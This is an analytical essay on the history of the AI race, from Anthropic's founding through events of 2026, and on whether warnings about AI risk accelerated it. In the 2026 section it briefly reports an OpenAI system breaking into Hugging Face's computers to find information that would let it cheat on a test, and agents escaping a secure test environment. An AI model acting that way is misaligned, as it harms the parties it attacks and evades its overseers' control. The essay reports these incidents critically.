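Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, had guided the scaling research and helped lead the work on GPT-3. He left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown joined them, so four of the ten people who wrote the scaling paper helped start a competitor.

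Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised its first $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, who had argued with Amodei about AI risk on the phone ten years earlier, led the round. Eric Schmidt also invested, two months after his commission called on the United States to compete harder in AI.

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had shared a belief at OpenAI that models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers used more computing power. He said they also believed that making models larger was not enough without work on alignment. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left because of the Microsoft deal or because OpenAI was selling its technology. He said they had disagreed about how to do such things, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

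The founders wanted to work on safety because of these beliefs. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives Anthropic's main reason for needing to build some of the world's most powerful models itself. Some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and a safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Safety researchers therefore needed large models to study, and these were expensive. Anthropic has also argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be among the leaders.

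The first argument is a good reason to have access to large models, but a weaker reason to train the best ones or sell them, since researchers might learn much of what they need from a model slightly behind the leaders. However, a company that depends on investors may not be able to stay behind, because customers usually want the best model.

The second argument is close to the one Altman had made to Musk in 2015, with OpenAI now in Google's place. It has the same weakness, since in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding a fourth team reduces the average gap between the best two by a fifth, which leaves the leader less room for caution. Scott Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022) made a broader complaint that people worried about AI were friendly with the companies building it and often worked for them. He compared this to environmental activists and oil companies forming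 one happy "fossil fuel community".

After Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, the company replaced them and kept building frontier models, so two companies now had the knowledge to build such models instead of one. This was true even though the founders could say they hadn't brought new people into the race, since they had already been building these models at OpenAI.

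## The race after ChatGPT, November 2022 to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google and Anthropic already had similar chatbots but had chosen not to release them. Within three years, at least six companies were openly competing to build AGI or superintelligence, and the leaders of most of them had said that such AI might wipe out humanity.

### Why Google and Anthropic had waited

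The neural network design behind ChatGPT came from researchers at Google, which had built a rival chatbot called LaMDA. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Grant and Metz gave two reasons in the New York Times why Google hesitated to replace its search engine with a chatbot. Chatbots mixed fact with fiction and could produce hate speech, which might turn people against the company. They also threatened Google's advertising, which brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue, because someone who gets a perfect answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an ad.

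Neither reason had anything to do with losing control of AI. Sebastian Mallaby, Demis Hassabis's biographer, gives a similar account of DeepMind. According to Rosa Del Mar, he said that DeepMind and Anthropic were reluctant to release chatbots because the chatbots could be offensive and made things up. Hassabis had also underrated the technology. He doubted that a program with no experience of the world beyond text could become generally intelligent, until GPT-3 made him reconsider in 2020.

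Dario Amodei gives a different reason for Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that the company had an early version before ChatGPT came out but didn't release it for fear of "kick[ing] off an arms race", as Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports. He called the decision "very commercially expensive". Amodei was speaking more than three years later and had a reputation for caution to protect, but his account is plausible, since Anthropic did have a model and did wait. If he is right about the motive, this is a rare case of a company giving up a lead because it feared starting a race.

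Delaying Claude achieved little because Anthropic could not stop a competitor from releasing a chatbot first. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and according to NDTV, Claude followed in March 2023.

### Code red

Google's managers responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red". According to Fortune (2023), the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said the phrase wasn't his but didn't deny that someone had used it. Grant and Metz, who obtained a memo and a recording, reported that Pichai had upended the work of many groups. Google moved staff to new AI products from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with harmful content) and other departments. Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that the company also asked the two founders to help with strategy.

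Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Satya Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. That spring Google learned that Samsung might replace it with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk. Hassabis told Mallaby that his rivals had "parked the tanks on our front lawn".

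In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory, Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. He was now running Google's attempt to catch up, although he had once hoped that a single careful team would be so far ahead that nobody could rush it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggested in 2013 that a race usually becomes more dangerous when the teams learn how capable their rivals are. ChatGPT's release showed everyone at once how capable OpenAI was. It also showed that a company could release an unreliable chatbot and gain customers, so caution began to look like a commercial mistake.

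Google later put OpenAI under pressure in turn. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI because of Google's new model, Gemini 3. Goldman (2025) reported that he promised staff a better model the following week.

### Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement

ChatGPT and GPT-4 also changed the minds of two people who had done much to make them possible. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He no longer believed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

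One of his reasons was how fast such machines can share what they learn. People have to explain what they learn to others in words, while a thousand copies of one neural network can each read different text and then combine the changes to their connections, so every copy has learned from all of it. Hinton also told the newspaper that Google had been careful until Microsoft challenged its search business, and that the competition might be impossible to stop.

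Yoshua Bengio, who in 2015 had blamed such worries on too much science fiction, told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that human-level AI might be only a few years or a couple of decades away. He had previously thought it would take decades or even centuries. In 2025 he founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, to develop safer kinds of AI. Both men had known the argument for years, and the main change was in their estimate of how soon it would matter.

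David Krueger, who had studied under Bengio, saw the subject become respectable in stages. From about 2020, researchers needed alignment methods to make language models follow instructions, so they accepted alignment as a technical problem, though most still didn't think of it as a matter of human survival. In 2021 and 2022, professors who had been in the field as long as he had began telling him they feared human extinction, but many hinted at it first to see how he would react.

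In April 2023, *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) described how the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about whether AI might kill everyone on Earth. Krueger asked why so many AI researchers still dismissed the danger and proposed a public statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May. Nobody laughed when a reporter raised the subject at the White House that week.

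The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single 22-word sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran the three leading laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and Bill Gates also signed, but Yann LeCun did not.

Unlike the open letter of 2015, the statement mentioned extinction explicitly, so by signing it the heads of all three laboratories publicly accepted that AI might cause human extinction. From then on, anyone who followed the news could have heard of the danger.

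A survey of researchers by Grace and colleagues that October showed that acceptance was still far from universal. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) agreed that the fear of extinction had gone mainstream, but argued that the greatest risks usually come from the people who control a technology. OpenAI's founders had worried both about extinction and about who would control AI.

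All three laboratories kept developing AI after the statement, which had not called for a halt. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control superintelligence. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had taken second place to products.

### Musk, Meta and DeepSeek

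In March 2023, two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute had published a more demanding letter, which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed it. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not give the letter as the reason.

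Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month, and he announced it in July. He said its AI would be safe because it would be as curious as possible and would find humanity interesting. Curiosity is a weak safeguard, since a machine can be interested in people without caring what happens to them. Musk had also gone from warning about AI to founding a laboratory in 2015, when he helped start OpenAI, which was now the rival he distrusted.

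xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and Musk now also profits from a competitor's growth. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing power of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres, which supplies more than 300 megawatts, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 after Meta's models had disappointed. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, each more than twice what Google had paid in 2012 for Hinton and his two students. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it gave away. That is a much weaker acknowledgement than signing the extinction statement, but it shows he knew of the issue.

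DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, surprised the American companies in January 2025 by releasing R1, a model that anyone could download and that did about as well as one of OpenAI's best on several tests. DeepSeek said the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research or the purchase of chips. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

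R1 suggested that a small team could follow the leaders closely for far less money, but DeepSeek still needed capital. In June 2026 the company raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, as the law firm Cravath (2026) noted in a newsletter.

DeepSeek's success also gave American companies and officials a stronger reason not to slow down. Amodei responded within days by calling for stricter controls on chip exports to China. He wanted to preserve an American lead, which he thought would make democracies safer and give them more time.

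### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. In September 2023 it said it would pause training more powerful models, whatever its competitors did, if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities.

In January 2026 Amodei warned of "real danger" from superhuman AI in a 38-page essay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. It explained that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic instead promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

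That reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023, when it made the promise. A promise to pause unilaterally matters only when competitors are not pausing. By now the competition had become harder to leave, though Amodei still understood the danger at least as well as before. In April, Altman's new statement of principles omitted OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project.

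### The laboratories ask for a slowdown

By the summer of 2026, AI was helping to build better AI. Altman said "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk agreed, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

That July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The same month, one of OpenAI's systems broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, looking for secret information that would help it cheat on a test.

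OpenAI paused parts of its development after the break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Fortune reported a second pause in training in late September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again. These delays were real, but they followed accidents with OpenAI's own systems, and years of warnings had not produced anything similar. OpenAI still released a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

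Several insiders spoke out within days of that release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He stayed at Anthropic, which he thought was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

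On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) describes his plan, which had three main parts:

- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.
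- The US government would let companies agree on safety standards, and on limits to the rate of progress, without breaking competition law.
- Democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's. Amodei thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest.

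Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably. The 2013 race model helps explain why rivals who accept the risk would want an agreement, but reaching one is difficult because it requires trust. A company could do only the first part of Amodei's plan alone, and that part does not by itself slow anyone down.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the companies could slow down at any time, but that competition and upcoming stock-market listings discouraged them from doing so. However, OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work.

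The US government was also an obstacle. "We can't pause," said the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, because China wouldn't. Krueger disputes that reasoning. He told Canadian members of parliament that governments could halt development everywhere by controlling or even dismantling the very few factories that make advanced AI chips. Under this plan governments wouldn't have to trust each other, but the ones involved would still have to want to stop.

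### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence was largely Amodei's essay and the replies to it, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

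The subscribers objected to private agreements between competitors, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if such agreements controlled its safety. By then, people on both sides of a dispute about slowing AI could take the risk of extinction for granted.

Public statements of agreement are weak evidence of a deal, and the companies went on releasing models. The suit still shows why coordination was legally risky. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less than they would if they competed, and a coordinated slowdown would do that, whatever its motive. Amodei had anticipated this and asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption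 "a ruse". Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting on safety.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published the best evidence so far on whether Anthropic was slowing down. A small team had spent 11 weeks between August and October studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the details.

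The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Amodei made his appeal in the middle of the study, so METR could not have measured its effect. Still, Anthropic had probably been speeding up when Amodei asked for a slowdown.

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable precaution in a race, and it also protects Anthropic's lead. But withholding the evidence makes it harder for outsiders and competitors to check what Anthropic is doing, and any agreement to slow down would require such checks.

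METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. It agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement said that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It also accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic had weakened them in February, but it had announced the change.

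The signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which has warned about superintelligence for longer than any other organisation. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. The signatures are poor evidence of support for a slowdown, because people who wanted AI to slow down and people who wanted it to speed up could both object to one company's claim to be the responsible one.

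*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering, the largest ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

### The White House accord

In September, President Trump rejected calls to regulate AI and described efforts to limit it as part of a "conspiracy", but on 29 September his administration announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

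On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the accord's first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

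An auditor with real access might find a problem that makes a company delay a model. But the companies face no legal penalty for breaking these promises, and they set no deadline for the audits. They also did not agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

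## Whether warnings about AI helped start the race

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky had spent about twenty years warning that AGI would probably kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He thought Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AGI.

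Yudkowsky said he couldn't know whether Altman was mocking him, and Altman declined to comment, according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a copy of a Bloomberg newsletter. That month Altman also posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, according to TIME (2023). Others have made a similar claim seriously. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who run LessWrong, saying that their movement played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They said they would feel better about a world without any of the three, though they weren't certain. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted them, agreed about the influence but thought it was to the movement's credit.

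The causal argument behind these remarks goes like this:

1. People worried about AI risk helped DeepMind's founders find money and contacts.
2. Google's purchase of DeepMind prompted Altman and Elon Musk to start OpenAI.
3. OpenAI produced ChatGPT and trained the people who founded Anthropic.
4. Without these companies, the race would have started later or been milder.

### Money, introductions and methods

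Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn invested later and joined the board. But DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI before any of this happened. Shane Legg had got the idea from Ray Kurzweil, an optimist. Hassabis had spent a year trying to reach Thiel and might have met him another way.

Thiel is also a poor example of someone who acted on the warnings. He funded Yudkowsky's institute, but he worried more about technology moving too slowly, and the New Statesman (2025) quotes him as saying that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist". The community worried about AI brought Hassabis and Thiel together, but Thiel did not invest out of fear of AI.

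It's hard to say whether DeepMind could have replaced Thiel. Altman has said that people were afraid to talk to him when he wanted to start an AGI project, and that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" (Fortune (2025)). This account makes him look brave, but it matches what Legg remembered about job applicants. If AGI was still that unpopular in 2014, an AGI company with no product would have had very few possible backers in 2010. Losing Thiel might have delayed DeepMind by a year or two, or ended it.

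Good evidence links Google's purchase of DeepMind to the founding of OpenAI. In his first email to Musk, Altman proposed that someone other than Google should build AGI first. People worried about AI risk also helped OpenAI directly. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were already interested in AI safety, attended a dinner in 2015 at which Altman discussed starting a laboratory. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, roughly a fifth of everything OpenAI raised in donations, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety, but its money also paid for the research, and its support was a sign to worried engineers that OpenAI was a respectable place to work.

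Anthropic owes the most to the community. Tallinn led its first funding round, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, took part. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported effective altruism, invested $500 million, about 70 percent of the roughly $700 million Anthropic had raised before ChatGPT came out.

Safety research also made AI products better. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the method that its safety team and DeepMind's had tested on the backflip in 2017. Christiano, who had led that work at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the method mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He may be right about the method, but OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020 without causing a panic at Google, so either this kind of training or the free, simple chat page made a large difference.

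### Yudkowsky and Tallinn on their own part

Yudkowsky has judged OpenAI more harshly than its commercial rivals have. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people involved had done with their lives mattered in comparison. He recalled that everyone working on AGI had once attended the same conference and discussed how to handle it together, and he blamed Musk for ending this out of dislike for Hassabis. On a podcast in early 2023, he said that after OpenAI's creation he had cried alone late at night, thinking of humanity, "We will not rise above."

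He was probably thinking of the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, and he seems to have overrated it. The people there agreed to support research, but not to share AGI, slow down or stop hiring from one another, and Google, Facebook and Baidu had already been competing for researchers for two years. His account also leaves out that, according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology*, he had helped convince Musk to take the risk seriously. Other accounts credit Hassabis, but in either case Musk went into AI because of a warning about it.

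Tallinn has been more willing to discuss his own responsibility. He told Edge that everyone "on a causal path" to a new technology, including the people who fund it, is partly responsible for making sure it benefits humanity. By that standard, he was partly responsible for both DeepMind and Anthropic.

Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* describes how Jaan Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care". In spring 2023 he said that "Plan A failed", and he was disappointed that none of the AI laboratories he had funded had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. He had been ambivalent about Anthropic from the start, because he welcomed a company focused on safety but thought "this is proliferation". He still considered it far more careful than the other laboratories he had seen,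 but said, "I'm not sure if anyone should be" doing such work.

Tallinn has since argued more fully in his defence that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he hadn't, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He adds that he can give his profits to AI safety. The funding argument is plausible for 2021, when investors were eager to fund anyone who had worked on GPT-3, but less so for DeepMind in its early years. It also weakens his original plan, because a founder who can easily find other investors has little reason to obey those worried about AI. Tallinn's small stake in DeepMind would not have let him stop its sale to Google.

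### Would it have happened anyway?

Most of the technology industry had never paid attention to the people giving the warnings. When Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that everyone in the early 2010s had been trying to avoid an AI race, a reader objected that "everyone" certainly didn't include Nvidia, the big technology companies or academia. The reader had recently met a very knowledgeable fourth-year doctoral student who asked, "what's alignment?" This is a good objection to the idea that the warnings moved the whole industry, but a few founders and investors could start companies without the rest of the industry knowing why.

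The stronger reason to think the race would have come anyway is that neural networks were making money. Google began designing its own AI chips because it calculated in 2013 that it would need to double the computing power of its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), by Norman Jouppi and colleagues at the company. Gamers had already paid for the development of fast graphics processors, and the internet had supplied the pictures and text to train on. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, while working on translation.

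Companies and laboratories with no known interest in AI risk also did much of the early work on language models:

| Date | Developer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Google | A language model with up to 137 billion parameters, which used only a small share of them for each word |
| December 2017 | Baidu | Formulas predicting how a network's errors fall as it gets more training data |
| February 2018 | Allen Institute for AI | ELMo, a network that learned from ordinary text and then helped with other language tasks |
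| October 2019 | Google | T5, with 11 billion parameters |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters |
| April 2021 | Huawei | PanGu-α, with up to 200 billion parameters |
| May 2022 | Meta | OPT, with 175 billion parameters |

The institute run by Oren Etzioni, who had dismissed the warnings, released ELMo four months before OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018. Huawei announced a model of GPT-3's size 11 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and Meta announced one after two years. These delays understate OpenAI's lead because both companies already knew from GPT-3 that such a model was worth building, and Meta was openly trying to match GPT-3.

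The most revealing case is Baidu, whose researchers found that errors fall along a power law as training data grows, more than two years before OpenAI published its own scaling laws. Baidu had plenty of money but didn't build anything like GPT-3. OpenAI did, partly because its leaders thought a larger model might be a step towards AGI. So companies without that belief had the chips, the text and even the formula, but were slower to invest in large models.

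But people can believe in AGI without fearing it. Kurzweil had been predicting superhuman machines to large audiences for years, and Legg's example shows that such predictions could be enough to start someone on a career in AGI. Even if nobody had warned about AI, some of the same people would have tried to build it.

### How much time they could have saved

The timing of GPT-3 gives a rough estimate of how much OpenAI sped up the development of large language models. In February 2020, Microsoft's largest language model had about 11 times as many parameters as OpenAI's largest a year earlier. Another year of growth at that rate would have produced a model slightly larger than GPT-3 by February 2021, nine months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Nine months is probably an underestimate, since Microsoft and others were already reacting to GPT-2.

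For a longer estimate, suppose that no other company would have spent more than $1 million on such an experiment. The cloud company Lambda estimated in 2020 that the computing for GPT-3 would cost about $4.6 million. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, the price would take about five and a half years to fall from $4.6 million to $1 million. This is probably too long, because researchers would also have found ways to train models with less computing power, and Google could easily have spent more than $1 million.

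OpenAI therefore probably brought large language models forward by nine months to five years, and two or three years is a reasonable guess. People in the safety community who have estimated how far the whole movement brought AGI forward mostly guess a few years, though some have suggested more than ten.

ChatGPT itself may have sped up the race less. Meta released a chatbot in August 2022, and Character.AI opened its chatbot service to the public in September, two months before ChatGPT came out. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google after it declined to release their earlier chatbot. Without ChatGPT, another company would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two, although these chatbots also relied on what everyone had learned from GPT-3.

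Starting the AI race three years later would not necessarily have delayed AGI by three years. Chips would have kept improving for other uses, so developers who started late could have made larger models straight away and caught up quickly. They would also have had less time to study weaker models before building dangerous ones. But AI companies have paid for much of the recent progress in chips, so chips would have improved more slowly without their orders. AGI would probably have been delayed by less than the start of the race, but any estimate of how much less would be a guess.

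Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the race would probably also have been milder for a while. Google had good commercial reasons not to release a chatbot, and Microsoft relied on OpenAI for the model it used to challenge Google. Google might have kept its chatbots private until Meta or another start-up forced it to respond.

### Ambition and distrust

Personal rivalry explains a lot of what the founders did. Musk recalled competing with Demis Hassabis to recruit Ilya Sutskever in 2015: "It was mostly Demis on one side and me on the other" (Fortune (2023)). He has also described OpenAI as a "counterweight to Google" that became a profit-seeking company effectively controlled by Microsoft, which was "Not what I intended at all" (Fortune (2023)). Emails between OpenAI's founders show that they also distrusted Hassabis.

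Musk and Altman worried about Hassabis controlling AGI because they thought it would give its owner enormous power, and they had learned this from many of the same writers who said it might kill everyone. Without the fear of extinction, Altman might still have wanted to beat Google, since his first email treated AGI as something that would be built anyway and that Google shouldn't own. Musk's quarrel with Larry Page, however, was about whether human extinction mattered. If Musk had never heard that AI might cause it, he would probably have spent his money on rockets instead of supplying about a third of OpenAI's donations.

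This also applies to Anthropic. Its founders had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, and people who leave a company after a dispute often start a competitor. But this dispute was about how to handle a dangerous technology, and the founders raised their first money from people who shared their concern.

### Was the risk talk marketing?

Some critics think companies warn about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make part of this case in *AI Risks* (2023). They call the doomsayers' warnings "hype" that can distract from present harms such as biased policing. They also point out that the regulations Altman and Mark Zuckerberg wanted would be expensive to follow, which would protect large companies from start-ups. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) goes further and accuses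 people who warn about extinction of doing their best to accelerate AI.

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the movement, have a different theory. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the goal of building AGI to a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and those ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that companies use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They also say that nobody can properly test a system like AGI for safety, because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do.

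Gebru and Torres's theory works only if the founders believe much of what they say, though the two are often grouped with people who call the warnings marketing. If the talk of superintelligence were only advertising, it couldn't explain why anyone tried to build it. Their paper therefore supports the claim that these ideas helped to start the race. The link to eugenics is a weaker explanation, since a founder can want to build AGI for money or out of curiosity without accepting any of the ideologies listed in the paper.

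One objection to the marketing theory is that the worry is much older than the companies. I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener wrote about it decades earlier, when they had no AI products to sell. According to Capital Brief, Altman told a conference in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Greg Brockman's remark that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies comes from a private email that wasn't meant for customers. If warnings of extinction sold AI well, other companies would copy them, but Nvidia and Meta have profited from AI while mostly playing down the danger.

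However, the age of the worry doesn't show how companies use it now. People can sincerely believe something that is also good for business. OpenAI got a great deal of publicity by holding back GPT-2, and Schneier and Sanders note that large American companies lobbied to keep general-purpose AI out of the strictest European rules while calling for regulation at home. The best early example is Hassabis's warning to Musk about superintelligent machines, which helped DeepMind gain an investor. Marketing explains such episodes better than it explains why the founders became interested in AGI at a time when expressing that interest mostly put people off.

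### How a small community had so much influence

Sociologists and other scholars have begun to study the movement. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into a single community that both produces knowledge about AI risk and recruits new members. The paper examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might find the subject on a forum, get advice to work on it, win an essay prize and then join a company or government office where other members already work.

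This helps explain how a few hundred people could matter to a large industry. The advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommended jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, so people who wanted to reduce the risk went to work for companies in the race. Ahmed and colleagues also worry that a community which funds, reviews and cites its own work may not get enough outside criticism. That concern is fair, but a closed community can still be right about AI. Most of the activities they describe grew after 2015, so their study is better evidence of how the movement spread than of whether DeepMind or OpenAI needed it.

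### Did cautious companies make the race safer?

Defenders of these companies say the alternative was a race among people who had never taken the danger seriously. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that keeping careful companies ahead might help because a team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and release nothing until it was confident. He also wrote that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones that could be shamed, which he thought in 2022 were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

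There is some evidence that having companies worried about extinction in the race made it more cautious. Anthropic delayed releasing Claude and developed a method of training models to follow written principles. It published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar policies within nine months. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to set limits on the risks they would accept. Companies with no history of worrying about extinction would have been less likely to invent such policies. However, Anthropic has since dropped its own promise to pause.

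The three companies Alexander named were racing mainly against each other, which weakens the defence. A careful company can wait without being overtaken if it has a long lead, but not if two other careful companies are close behind. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders had each decided that the existing careful company wasn't careful enough. According to Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*, Yudkowsky called OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but he added that "None of this makes a difference" and that the law should shut them all down.
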